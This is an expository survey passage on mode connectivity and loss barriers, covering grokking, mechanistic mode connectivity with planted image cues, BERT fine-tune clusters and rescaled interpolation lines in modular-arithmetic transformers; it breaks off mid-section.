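# Mode connectivity tests across grokking, induction-head formation and emergent language-model abilities

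## Loss barriers, connecting paths and abrupt changes in training

Two trained neural networks of the same design are mode connected when some path leads from the parameters of one to those of the other and every network along the way still performs well. Researchers had built such paths for a few networks by 2016, and in 2018 two groups published search methods that worked on modern image classifiers from separate training runs. Researchers have since applied the same test within single runs, including runs in which an ability appears abruptly. In those runs, they test whether the networks before and after the jump belong to one connected region of good solutions or are separated by a barrier of networks that perform badly.

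A network's settings are its weights, the numbers it uses when it multiplies and combines its inputs to compute an answer. A toy network may have four weights, and a large language model has billions. A list of all D weights is one point in a D-dimensional space called weight space, and training moves that point in small steps.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples, so lower is better. Training loss is computed on the examples the network learns from, and test loss on examples it never trains on. Some studies use the error rate, the share of wrong answers, instead of the loss.

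A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Researchers can interpolate between the weights of two checkpoints of the same network and measure the loss of the resulting networks without further training.

In grokking, a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training set. In the standard setting, a small network learns modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) from part of the full table of answers. Training accuracy soon comes close to 100%, while test accuracy stays near chance. This plateau can last for most of the run before test accuracy climbs.

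Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or word fragment) and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred once, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". In small transformers, induction heads tend to form within a short window of training, during which the model gets sharply better at predicting repeated text.

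An emergent ability is a benchmark skill that appears to jump from near chance as training or scale increases. The jump may come from the scoring, because results on a benchmark that credits only fully correct answers can rise suddenly while the model's probabilities improve gradually. Many reports of emergence compare models of different sizes, which have different numbers of weights. No path in a common weight space joins such models, so mode connectivity tests apply directly only to checkpoints of one size.

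### Three baselines for a loss barrier

The simplest path between networks A and B is the straight line

θ(s) = (1 − s)θA + sθB, with s running from 0 to 1.

As s goes from 0 to 1, each weight changes linearly from its value in A to its value in B, so at s = ½ it is the average of the two. Researchers measure the loss L(s) at several points along this line. A loss barrier is the rise in loss along the path, but this definition doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the rise.

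*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses the average of the two endpoint error rates as the baseline. It measures error at 30 points and counts two networks as linearly mode connected (joined by a straight line with almost no barrier) if the error rises less than 2 percentage points above that average. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) uses a baseline that varies with s. It subtracts (1 − s)LA + sLB, the height of the line that joins the endpoint losses, from the loss at each point, then takes the largest difference. An earlier definition, in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), was made for two moments of one training run. Its baseline is the worse endpoint, so the path crosses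 a barrier only if some point on it has a higher loss than both endpoints.

The three baselines are the same when the endpoint losses are equal, but they differ when the loss has fallen between the checkpoints, as it normally does in training. Suppose checkpoint A has a loss of 3.0 and the later checkpoint B has a loss of 2.0. Along the straight path between them, the loss is 2.8 at the midpoint and never exceeds 3.0. Its gap above the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses is widest at the midpoint.

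| Baseline | Calculation | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the endpoint losses | 3.0 − 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Line joining the endpoint losses | 2.8 − 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Worse endpoint | 3.0 − 3.0 | 0 |

The 0.5 comes entirely from the fall in loss. The highest point on the path is A, so the figure would be the same if the loss fell linearly from 3.0 to 2.0. A barrier measured against the average of the endpoint losses is always at least half the difference between them. Entezari and colleagues therefore preferred the moving baseline, which gives zero when the loss changes linearly.

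The 0.3 reflects how the loss changes along the route: it falls by only 0.2 over the first half of the line and by 0.8 over the second. A positive value doesn't require any point on the route to be worse than the starting point, and the 0 in the last row shows that none is. The moving baseline can also give the largest of the three figures. If the loss were still 2.9 at s = 0.9, where the moving baseline is 2.1, the barrier would be 0.8, again with no point above 3.0. The worse-endpoint figure is never larger than either of the others, so a barrier that is still positive by that measure is the most robust finding.

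Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?*, used "barrier" more loosely, to mean any stretch of rising loss along the line. If the loss goes from 3.0 down to 2.5, up to 2.8 and down to 2.0, the path has a barrier in this sense, even though the loss never exceeds its value at the worse endpoint.

The choice of baseline matters little in much of the literature, because the definitions there assume endpoints of about equal quality. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines the average-based barrier under this assumption, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the barrier with a moving baseline. Checkpoints from before and after a sudden improvement violate the assumption on whichever loss shows the improvement. In grokking, the two checkpoints may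 have nearly the same training loss but very different test losses, so the baseline hardly matters for the training-loss curve but matters a great deal for the test-loss curve.

A single maximum also discards the shape of the curve. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, noted that the barrier measure cannot go below zero and so misses points that are better than both endpoints. Kiss and colleagues found such points using ResNet-20 image classifiers at 16 times the usual width. After aligning the hidden units of two networks, they mixed about 10% of the second into the first, and test accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points, a small gain that a barrier figure would not show.

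The same barrier height can also mean different things in different settings. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of eight-layer linear networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair had the same initialization but different data orders. The test error barrier was 0.06 percentage points with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which steps downhill on small random batches of examples), using a moderate learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. It was about 74 points with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. A linear network can only compute a linear map, however many layers it has, so it is hard to read the 74-point barrier as a sign that the two networks solve the task in very different ways. Barrier heights are safest to compare within one architecture and one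 training recipe.

### Permutation symmetry

Two networks can compute the same function and still show a barrier, because the hidden units of a network have no natural order. Four weights are enough to see it. Let

f(x) = a1·b1·x + a2·b2·x

be a network with two hidden units. The target output is x, the loss is the mean squared error, and the mean of x² over the data is 1. Write the weights in the order (a1, b1, a2, b2). The network (1, 1, 0, 0) does all its work in unit 1 and computes f(x) = x. The network (0, 0, 1, 1) does the same work in unit 2 and also computes f(x) = x. Both have zero loss.

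Halfway along the straight line, every weight is ½, so each unit contributes ¼x and the output is ½x. The error is ½x, so the squared error is ¼x² and the loss is 0.25. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is 0.25 under all three baselines. For comparison, a network with every weight at zero has a loss of 1.

These two networks perform the same computation and differ only in which unit carries it out. Swapping the units of the second network makes it identical to the first and removes the barrier. This is permutation symmetry. The number of equivalent orderings is the product of the factorials of the layer widths (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*), so it grows very fast. One hidden layer of ten units already has 3,628,800 orderings.

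Entezari and colleagues conjectured that loss barriers between separately trained networks come mostly from differences in how their units are ordered, and that in wide enough networks, some reordering (permutation) of the units would leave almost no barrier between most solutions that SGD finds. Their experiments on more than 3,000 networks did not refute this. They could not try every ordering, so much of the support is indirect. When they randomly shuffled the units of a single solution, the barriers between the shuffled copies resembled those between separate runs. Ainsworth and colleagues then found specific reorderings that removed the barrier between wide, separately trained networks, but could not find any that did so early in training. *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, a 2025 study of model width, reports that without any reordering, averaged networks improve steadily as the originals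 get wider and eventually match their performance.

Transformers have further symmetries. Within an attention head, for example, a change to one weight matrix can cancel an invertible change to another. Theus and colleagues allowed for several such transformations and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2-style language models. Reordering the units alone had often left barriers.

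Rescaling also changes the weights without changing the function. In the toy network, a unit with weights (1, 1) and a unit with weights (10, 0.1) both multiply x by 1. Their average, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies it by 3.025, which gives a loss of about 4.1. Larger rescaling factors can make the barrier arbitrarily high. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a general version for networks whose last two layers can be rescaled this way, and under further assumptions reordering the units does not help. These results don't show that training ever produces such lopsided pairs. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside on the ground that SGD tends to balance the weights.

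For separately trained networks, a loss barrier on the raw straight line between their weights is weak evidence that they differ in mechanism, the internal computation that produces the answers.

### Curved paths

The two toy networks are mode connected but not linearly mode connected. The loss is zero along the curved path with weights (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), where t runs from 0 to 90 degrees, because the output is (cos²t + sin²t)·x, which equals x for every t. The loss does not stay low along the straight line between the networks.

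There is no such formula for networks with millions of weights, so researchers have to search for a path. Freeman and Bruna did so in 2016 for a digit classifier and a next-word predictor, but their method struggled on a harder image task. Two groups independently published more capable methods in early 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) used a path with a single bend. The endpoints stay fixed, the bend starts at the midpoint of the straight line between them, and gradient descent moves it to lower the average loss along both segments. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) borrowed a technique from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the endpoints and moved it toward lower loss, looking for the path whose highest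 loss is as low as possible.

Both groups reported the same surprising result. For VGG-16, an image classifier, on a task with ten classes, Garipov and colleagues measured a test error of up to 90% in the middle of the straight line, no better than guessing. Paths with one bend kept the error nearly constant for all the networks they tried. Draxler and colleagues joined networks that differed in their behaviour as well as their weights. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, the deeper designs in the study, the sets of images that two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Gotmare and colleagues later found high-accuracy curves between networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes, initializations and amounts of regularization.

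Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, define the low-loss region as the set of all weights whose loss on a given dataset is below a chosen threshold. A curved-path search tests whether two networks lie in the same connected piece of that region. They adapted an existing low-loss path-finding algorithm to an image generator and an image-and-text model, and found such paths there too.

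If low-loss curves join nearly every pair of well-trained networks, finding one between two networks is little evidence that they work alike. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the networks are separated either, because the best path found gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible barrier. Testing the straight line between them is more selective, but it can show a barrier even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

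### Two checkpoints of one run

Unlike the pairs above, two checkpoints from a single run already have a path between them, the one training took.

If the training loss stayed under some threshold between two checkpoints, the weights after each step form a chain of closely spaced points in the low-loss region. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) examined the gaps between such points by measuring the loss at ten places between consecutive steps. In the SGD runs it describes, the loss typically dipped between two steps, so the gaps contain no barrier. The chain is therefore a curved low-loss path, and a search for one on the training loss will find it unless the search method fails. The plateau of a grokking run is the clearest case, since the training loss is already close to zero when the plateau begins. The same conclusion applies to a run whose training loss kept falling, because no point on its path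 has a higher loss than the earlier checkpoint. The existence of a low-loss path is uncertain only when the training loss spiked between the checkpoints.

The straight line comes with no such guarantee. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, drew lines from the weights at many points in a training run to the final weights, and measured the test loss at 100 points on each line. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the loss fell smoothly. For two larger image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, barriers appeared on lines starting from about iteration 16 of 62,560. They disappeared for starting points after iteration 8,000 for VGG-16 and 2,000 for ResNet-20. For a ResNet-50 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, barriers appeared from about iteration 256 of 112,590 and disappeared after iteration 50,000.

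These were ordinary runs that were not chosen for showing a sudden ability, so a straight-line barrier between two checkpoints does not by itself show that an abrupt change occurred. To link a barrier to a transition, an experiment needs comparison pairs from the same run that are similarly spaced but lie both before or both after the jump.

The training schedule can create barriers too. Gotmare and colleagues compared a run whose learning rate dropped in steps with one whose learning rate periodically jumped back up. In the stepped run, training loss fell almost linearly between the checkpoints they chose. In the run with jumps, training loss along the straight line between the epoch 70 and epoch 150 checkpoints rose well above its value at either end. Yet the region between those two checkpoints had a lower validation loss (loss on held-out data) than either of them, so whether a study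 finds a barrier can depend on whether it measures training or validation loss.

Test loss needs separate analysis because training does not minimize it and it need not stay low along the training path. At the start of a grokking transition, test loss is high by definition, so no path of low test loss can connect the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Researchers can still check whether test loss falls steadily along the straight line between the two checkpoints, stays high until near the end, or rises first.

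Reordered units are less of a concern within one run, since each unit keeps its label from step to step, but they are still possible. In the toy example, a run that drifted along the quarter circle would move the computation from unit 1 to unit 2 at zero loss, but the straight line between its endpoints would have a barrier of 0.25.

Sibling runs, which share a first stretch of training and then differ in data order, noise or a brief intervention, avoid part of this difficulty. They can be compared at the same level of performance, so the choice of baseline matters much less. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) takes each branch when its test accuracy first reaches 95%, measures test loss at 51 points on the straight line between branches, and skips the reordering of units because the branches share a past. As *AlphaWiSE* (2026) points out, a shared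 past does not guarantee that loss is flat along the line, so the test may or may not find a barrier. The shared past does provide a curved path between siblings, which runs back along one branch to the common checkpoint and out along the other. If the runs separated after the training set was fitted, training loss is low along this whole path.

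## Networks whose mechanisms are known to differ

A barrier between two checkpoints of one run is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the network's mechanism changed between them. Researchers can calibrate the test on pairs of networks whose mechanisms they know from other evidence, and two groups have produced such pairs. One group planted shortcuts in images to control what each network learned. The other fine-tuned many copies of one language model and sorted them by their mistakes.

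### Image classifiers with planted cues

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's mechanism by the interventions to which it is invariant. It assumes that each image results from independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes only one factor. A network is invariant to an intervention if its loss does not rise, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions on a chosen list. A classifier that recognizes ships by their hulls and one that recognizes them by the surrounding water may do equally well on ordinary photographs, but only the first still works when the water is replaced with grass.

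This definition is coarser than one based on internal computation. Two networks that compute the same function with different circuits count as mechanistically similar, because they respond identically to any change in the input.

To train networks with known differences, Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position indicated the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's color encoded the first digit of the class number and its position encoded the second. For a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from the matching class of another dataset. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that works, so those trained with a reliable cue depended on it, while those trained without one had to learn the photographs.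 The test images came in four versions: with the cue, without it, with a randomized cue, and with the right cue on the wrong photograph.

They then tried to connect VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers trained with cues to ones trained without. The straight line had a barrier. It still had one after they reordered the hidden units of one network, layer by layer, to match the activations of the other. A curve did work:

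θ(t) = (1 − t)²θA + 2t(1 − t)θM + t²θB,

where gradient descent chooses the weights θM to lower the average loss along the path. These quadratic paths stayed low on the data used to find them, but networks at different points on them responded differently to the altered images. The mechanism therefore changes somewhere along the curve while the loss stays low, which confirms that a curved path is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

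In a second experiment, closer to a before-and-after comparison, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then for 100 more epochs on images without them. They drew the straight line between the networks from the two stages, again after reordering. With a small or medium learning rate, the two networks remained linearly connected on images with cues, and the later one still followed the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the later network ignored the cue. A large learning rate also moves the weights further, so this contrast alone doesn't show whether the barrier came from a change of mechanism or from the greater distance. But a barrier also appeared at small learning rates when the cue had predicted the class perfectly in the first stage. In that case, the first network had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so further training had to build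 a new mechanism.

The group also created barriers deliberately, using connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the ordinary training loss on 2,500 cue-free images. The barrier term raises the loss on images with cues, up to a cap, at random points on the straight line between the fine-tuned network and the original. The invariance term moves the network's average internal representation of each class with the cue closer to its average without the cue. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 60% of the original training images had the box.

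| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Cue on wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Both added terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Invariance term only | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Barrier term only | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied on the box for most of its answers. The barrier term alone removed most of that dependence. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters imposed the barrier and the mechanism changed with it. However, the barrier did not determine what the new mechanism would be. On Dominoes, under the same conditions, the barrier term alone produced a network with 74.2% accuracy without the cue and 40.4% with it, so the network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right class.

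### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, without planting any mechanisms in them. They fine-tuned each copy on one of three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another (MNLI, 100 copies), whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates (QQP, 100 copies), or whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA, 48 copies). Within a task, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the final layer.

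Special test sets were used to identify the strategies behind similar scores. HANS, a diagnostic set for MNLI, contains many sentence pairs that a classifier will get wrong if it only compares words. For example, "The doctor thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the doctor". Other pairs in HANS catch classifiers that use a more syntactic shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. "If the train left, Anna missed it" does not imply "The train left". PAWS-QQP similarly scrambles the word order of Quora questions. For CoLA, the diagnostic sentences came from linguistics papers outside the training material.

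Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 examples at every tenth of the straight line between each pair of models. They summarized each line by its convexity gap, the largest barrier on any sub-segment. A barrier is the loss's greatest rise above a linear interpolation between the losses at the sub-segment's two ends. Suppose the loss at the start, quarter, middle, three-quarter point and end is 0.50, 0.45, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.50. The barrier between the endpoints is zero, but the loss at the middle is 0.04 higher than at the quarter and three-quarter points, so the convexity gap is 0.04.

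Clustering the models by this measure produced two groups for each task. The scores below are averages. MNLI is scored by accuracy and the other tasks by other standard metrics, and higher is better on all of them.

| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary validation set | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, HANS word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary validation set | 0.879 | 0.872 |
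| QQP, PAWS-QQP | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, unfamiliar sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the most convincing. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the word-overlap pairs. They did better than the larger cluster on the clause pairs, which suggests that they had not learned the syntax at all and so could not use a syntactic shortcut. Both clusters used shortcuts, and even the larger one got most of the word-overlap pairs wrong.

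The other tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the ordinary validation score predicted the clusters better than PAWS-QQP did, and Juneja and colleagues concede that scrambled word order may not correctly describe the difference. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single model, which happened to generalize best. Juneja and colleagues had also chosen the CoLA training script because it gave more pronounced barriers.

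Reordered units are an unlikely cause of the clusters, because an algorithm for aligning units within each attention head left their order unchanged, though a better ordering may exist. The sharpness of the minimum around each model also seems a weak explanation, since it predicted HANS accuracy poorly. Plain distance between the weights is harder to dismiss, because it separated the clusters about as well as the convexity gap did. The barriers may therefore partly reflect that some runs had travelled further apart.

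The clusters also formed during training. On QQP, models near the boundary between clusters tended to drift into the larger one, while models deep inside either cluster moved further in. Curved paths still joined models from different MNLI clusters at nearly constant validation loss, but the loss on the HANS word-overlap pairs peaked along these paths, as it did with the planted cues.

In the same study, barriers did not sort fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa by strategy. RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but formed no clear clusters.

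### From a barrier to a mechanism

Based on their experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with low loss on a dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. Equivalently, any two low-loss networks with the same invariances should be linearly connected once their weights are aligned.

Each condition limits how far the claim applies to training transitions. Both networks must perform well on the data used. A pair of checkpoints from before and after grokking meets this condition on the training set but not on the test set. The claim also covers only barriers that remain under every symmetry, and nobody can check all symmetries. Finding the best order of units is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use approximate searches. Transformers also have symmetries other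 than reordering units.

The conjecture is difficult to refute without an independent account of which interventions count. If two networks have a barrier between them but respond alike to every intervention tested, a defender of the conjecture can always suppose that they differ on one that nobody tried.

The conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms is supported by experiments. The theorem in Lubana and colleagues' appendix supports the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. It concerns networks with one hidden layer and input features of different complexity, where complexity is roughly the number of straight-line pieces needed to separate the classes. If the loss is zero all along the straight path between two networks, the same units must be active for each input in both. Networks that rely on features of unequal complexity cannot satisfy this, however their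 units are ordered, so there must be a barrier between them.

Results from ordinary image classifiers give some reason to doubt the conjecture. Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe but different random seeds. At standard and double width, large barriers remained after they aligned the units. Nothing in the recipe suggests that these networks rely on different features of the images. Perhaps the alignment algorithm missed a better ordering of the units, or the networks differ in some way that nobody measured. If neither is true, the conjecture fails for narrow networks.

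The converse claim, that linearly connected networks share a mechanism, is weaker still. The abstract of the workshop version, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, presents it as a result. The 2023 paper allows exceptions, and its own example is a linear model. Let

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and suppose that x1 and x2 both equal the correct answer throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first feature and the weights (0, 1) only the second. Every mixture (1 − s, s) also gives the correct answer, so the straight line has zero loss from end to end. Yet scrambling x1 ruins the first model and leaves the second untouched.

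Lubana and colleagues consider such cases mainly theoretical, because gradient training tends to learn all equally simple features at once. In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights together and ends at (½, ½). But a run can start with unequal weights, and in grokking one algorithm may gradually take over from another while both are present in the network.

The text classifiers are also evidence against the converse, that networks with no barrier between them share the same mechanisms. Within the larger MNLI cluster, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Models that Juneja and colleagues grouped together for their good linear connections could therefore generalize quite differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, likewise states that a barrier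 suggests that mechanisms differ, but that the absence of one does not guarantee that they match.

### The proof that a curved path exists

Lubana and colleagues also prove that, given enough surplus units, a continuous, possibly curved path of low loss joins any two networks that fit the data, however different their mechanisms. Their proof relies on a 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues, which requires only one unit per layer beyond the minimum.

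A commenter on an online forum objected that this theorem assumes a network of minimal size has only one solution, up to reordering. If so, the assumption excludes mechanistically distinct solutions, and the theorem cannot show that they are connected. The commenter later concluded that another result cited in the paper does support the proposition, but requires much wider networks.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that, for N training examples, the low-loss region is a single connected piece at every threshold if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons and each later layer is narrower than the one before. Roughly, N neurons are enough to hold the outputs fixed while the others move to new values, and the two halves can then swap roles. This version covers activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which let a reduced signal through for negative inputs.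 For ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, every hidden layer needs at least 2N neurons.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem requires 100,000 neurons in a layer. It also covers only fully connected networks, and Nguyen notes that it does not directly apply to the convolutional image classifiers in which others had found paths. For the classifiers with planted cues, the evidence for connectivity is therefore the quadratic paths themselves, which the gap in the proof does not affect.

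Two narrow networks that fit the training data may have no path between them, even a curved one, that preserves the fit. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) proves this for some networks with one hidden layer of at most N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. In a network with h hidden neurons, the activations on h training examples form an h-by-h matrix. If the target outputs for those examples are linearly independent, which requires at least h outputs, the network can fit them exactly only when the determinant of this matrix is not zero. Swapping two neurons swaps two columns of the matrix and reverses the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path from the original network to the swapped one must therefore pass through a determinant of zero, where the fit fails.

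These two networks compute the same function in the same way, but no path between them keeps a perfect fit throughout. So even a proof that no such curved path exists would not by itself show that two networks use different mechanisms.

### Barriers with other causes

Differences in the order of units can create an error barrier between two separate runs throughout training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports an experiment in which a single reordering, found at the end of training, removed the barrier between two runs at nearly every saved epoch. Earlier searches had failed to align networks early in training. This result suggests that a suitable order already exists at that stage and that the difficulty may lie in finding it.

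Averaging can also weaken the signals inside a network. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits *REPAIR* (2022) with showing that the variance of hidden activations can collapse even after alignment. If two units have equally variable, uncorrelated inputs, the average of those inputs has half the variance. Later layers then receive weaker signals than they would in either original network. REPAIR corrects this by rescaling the activations. If a barrier disappears after rescaling, it is poor evidence that the networks use different mechanisms.

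A more general account starts from how a network's outputs depend on its weights. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, considered sibling runs that separate at a shared checkpoint θ0. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output for input x, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. If g(x) no longer changes after θ0, then

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + g(x)·(θ − θ0).

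The output is now linear in the weights, so

f(x; (1 − s)θA + sθB) = (1 − s)f(x; θA) + s·f(x; θB).

When a network's output is linear in its weights, averaging the weights of networks A and B gives the same result as averaging their outputs. The averaged outputs usually perform at least as well as the two networks do on average, so the barrier disappears. This holds even if A and B use different mechanisms. The two-feature model above is linear in its weights, which is why its two solutions show no barrier.

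Jeffares and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of the network from each of a series of checkpoints and measured how much accuracy dropped when the copies' weights were averaged. They also measured how much the gradients changed over the epoch after each checkpoint. The drop in accuracy disappeared at about the time the gradients became more stable, most clearly in the final layer. But some gradients kept changing after that, so the network had not become fully linear in its weights.

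Pretraining complicated the explanation based on gradient stability. A network first trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, had a much lower barrier than one without pretraining, and its hidden and final layers stabilized earlier. But the gradients of its batch normalization weights, which rescale activations, changed more. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that gradient stability "cannot fully explain" linear connectivity. It is still a serious rival explanation whenever sibling runs become connected after some point in training. The runs may have settled on a mechanism by then, or their weights may only have entered a region where averaging does little harm.

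### Accuracy peaks near the ends of the line

Interpolation curves can also show small accuracy gains near the ends of the line between aligned networks. Kiss and colleagues, who found these gains, call them BUMP, for Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak. The name is easy to misread, because the peak is in accuracy rather than loss and is not at the midpoint.

The accuracy gain grew with width and depended on alignment. With mixing proportions chosen on the training data, it averaged 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the usual width, 0.12 at 8 times and 0.18 at 16 times. At standard and double width, where large barriers remained after alignment, the gain was negligible. Without alignment, the same procedure slightly reduced accuracy at 4, 8 and 16 times the usual width. Steps of the same length in random directions gave no gain, so the effect depends on moving toward another trained network.

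The mixed network at the peak seems to sharpen the decisions of the nearer original network without copying answers from the other. Its individual predictions don't support reading the peak as a blend of two mechanisms that beats both. At 16 times the usual width, it agreed with the nearer network on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images, and on most of the rest it chose that network's second guess. On average it corrected about 60 of the nearer network's errors. The farther network was right on about 41 of those images, and a third network that played no part in the mixture was right on about 39.

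A barrier measured from the endpoints leaves these gains out, but a measure that starts from the best point on the line, as the convexity gap can, counts the drop from that point as part of the barrier. Many studies would miss an effect this small, because a gain of 0.18 percentage points on a sample of 512 examples is less than one extra correct answer. The effect was often larger between partly trained networks than between finished ones, so a curve that bends near its ends does not reliably indicate that either network is close to a change of mechanism.

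## The straight line from memorization to generalization in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, researchers can follow a network as it switches from memorized answers to a general rule within a single training run. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a before-and-after connectivity test on such runs. Its main aim is to forecast grokking from oscillations in the training loss during the first few hundred steps. To explain these oscillations, it also plots the loss along straight lines toward the network that had just grokked.

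The model was a two-layer transformer with four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings that encode the input symbols. The tasks included addition modulo 97 and composing permutations of five objects. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By default, the learning rate was 0.0001, the weight decay was 1, and each step used the whole training set. With half of the sums in the training set, training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 300 steps, while validation accuracy took about 7,000 steps to reach that level. Smaller training sets lengthened the delay. The main landscape plots cover training sets with 30% and 80% of the examples.

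For the weights θt at step t and the weights θ* just after grokking, they plotted

f(α) = L(θt + α·δt), where δt points from θt toward θ*.

At α = 0 the network is the checkpoint itself. They drew these curves of training and validation loss for checkpoints throughout the run. They report two minima of the training loss, only one of which also minimizes the validation loss. They interpret this to mean that the network is in the other minimum during memorization and groks when it leaves that minimum's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to it.

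They first identify the two minima on a line that runs from the grokked weights back toward the initial ones, so neither endpoint comes from the plateau. They then extend the claim to lines from each checkpoint. They describe the 80% plots as similar to the 30% plots, except that the network reaches the better minimum sooner. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a smaller transformer on addition modulo 113 and found no delay before generalization when the training set held 60% or more of the sums. If the 80% run modulo 97 also had little or no plateau, the similarity between the plots weakens the escape account, because the two minima cannot by themselves explain why generalization comes late.

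### Rescaling the direction

Notsawo and colleagues did not simply join the two checkpoints. They adapted filter-wise normalization, a 2018 method for visualizing loss landscapes. A filter here is the row of weights that feeds one unit. For each row k, the method replaces the direction's entries wk(δ) with

wk(δ) · ‖wk(θt)‖ / ‖wk(δ)‖,

so that the step in each row is as long as the row itself. Single bias weights get the same treatment. The purpose is to make plots comparable between networks whose weights differ in scale.

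When the line is supposed to reach a particular network, rescaling usually makes it miss. Row k arrives at its value in θ* when

α = ‖wk(θ*) − wk(θt)‖ / ‖wk(θt)‖.

Unless this ratio is the same for every row, the rows arrive at different values of α and the line never passes through θ*.

The linear model with two redundant features shows how much this can matter. Its loss is zero whenever its two weights add up to 1. Suppose θt = (0.8, 0.2), θ* = (0.2, 0.8), and the correct answers have a mean square of 1. The difference between the networks is (−0.6, 0.6), and the loss is zero all along the straight line between them. If each weight counts as its own filter, rescaling turns the difference into (−0.8, 0.2). The loss along the rescaled line rises to 0.36 at α = 1, where the weights are (0, 0.4). The rescaled line also never reaches θ*, because the first weight reaches its target at α = 0.75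 and the second only at α = 3.

Rescaling also moves a row that barely changes between the checkpoints as far as a row that changes a lot. Even when θt is already close to θ*, a step of α = 1 is as large as the weights themselves, so most of the plotted curve can lie far beyond the grokked network.

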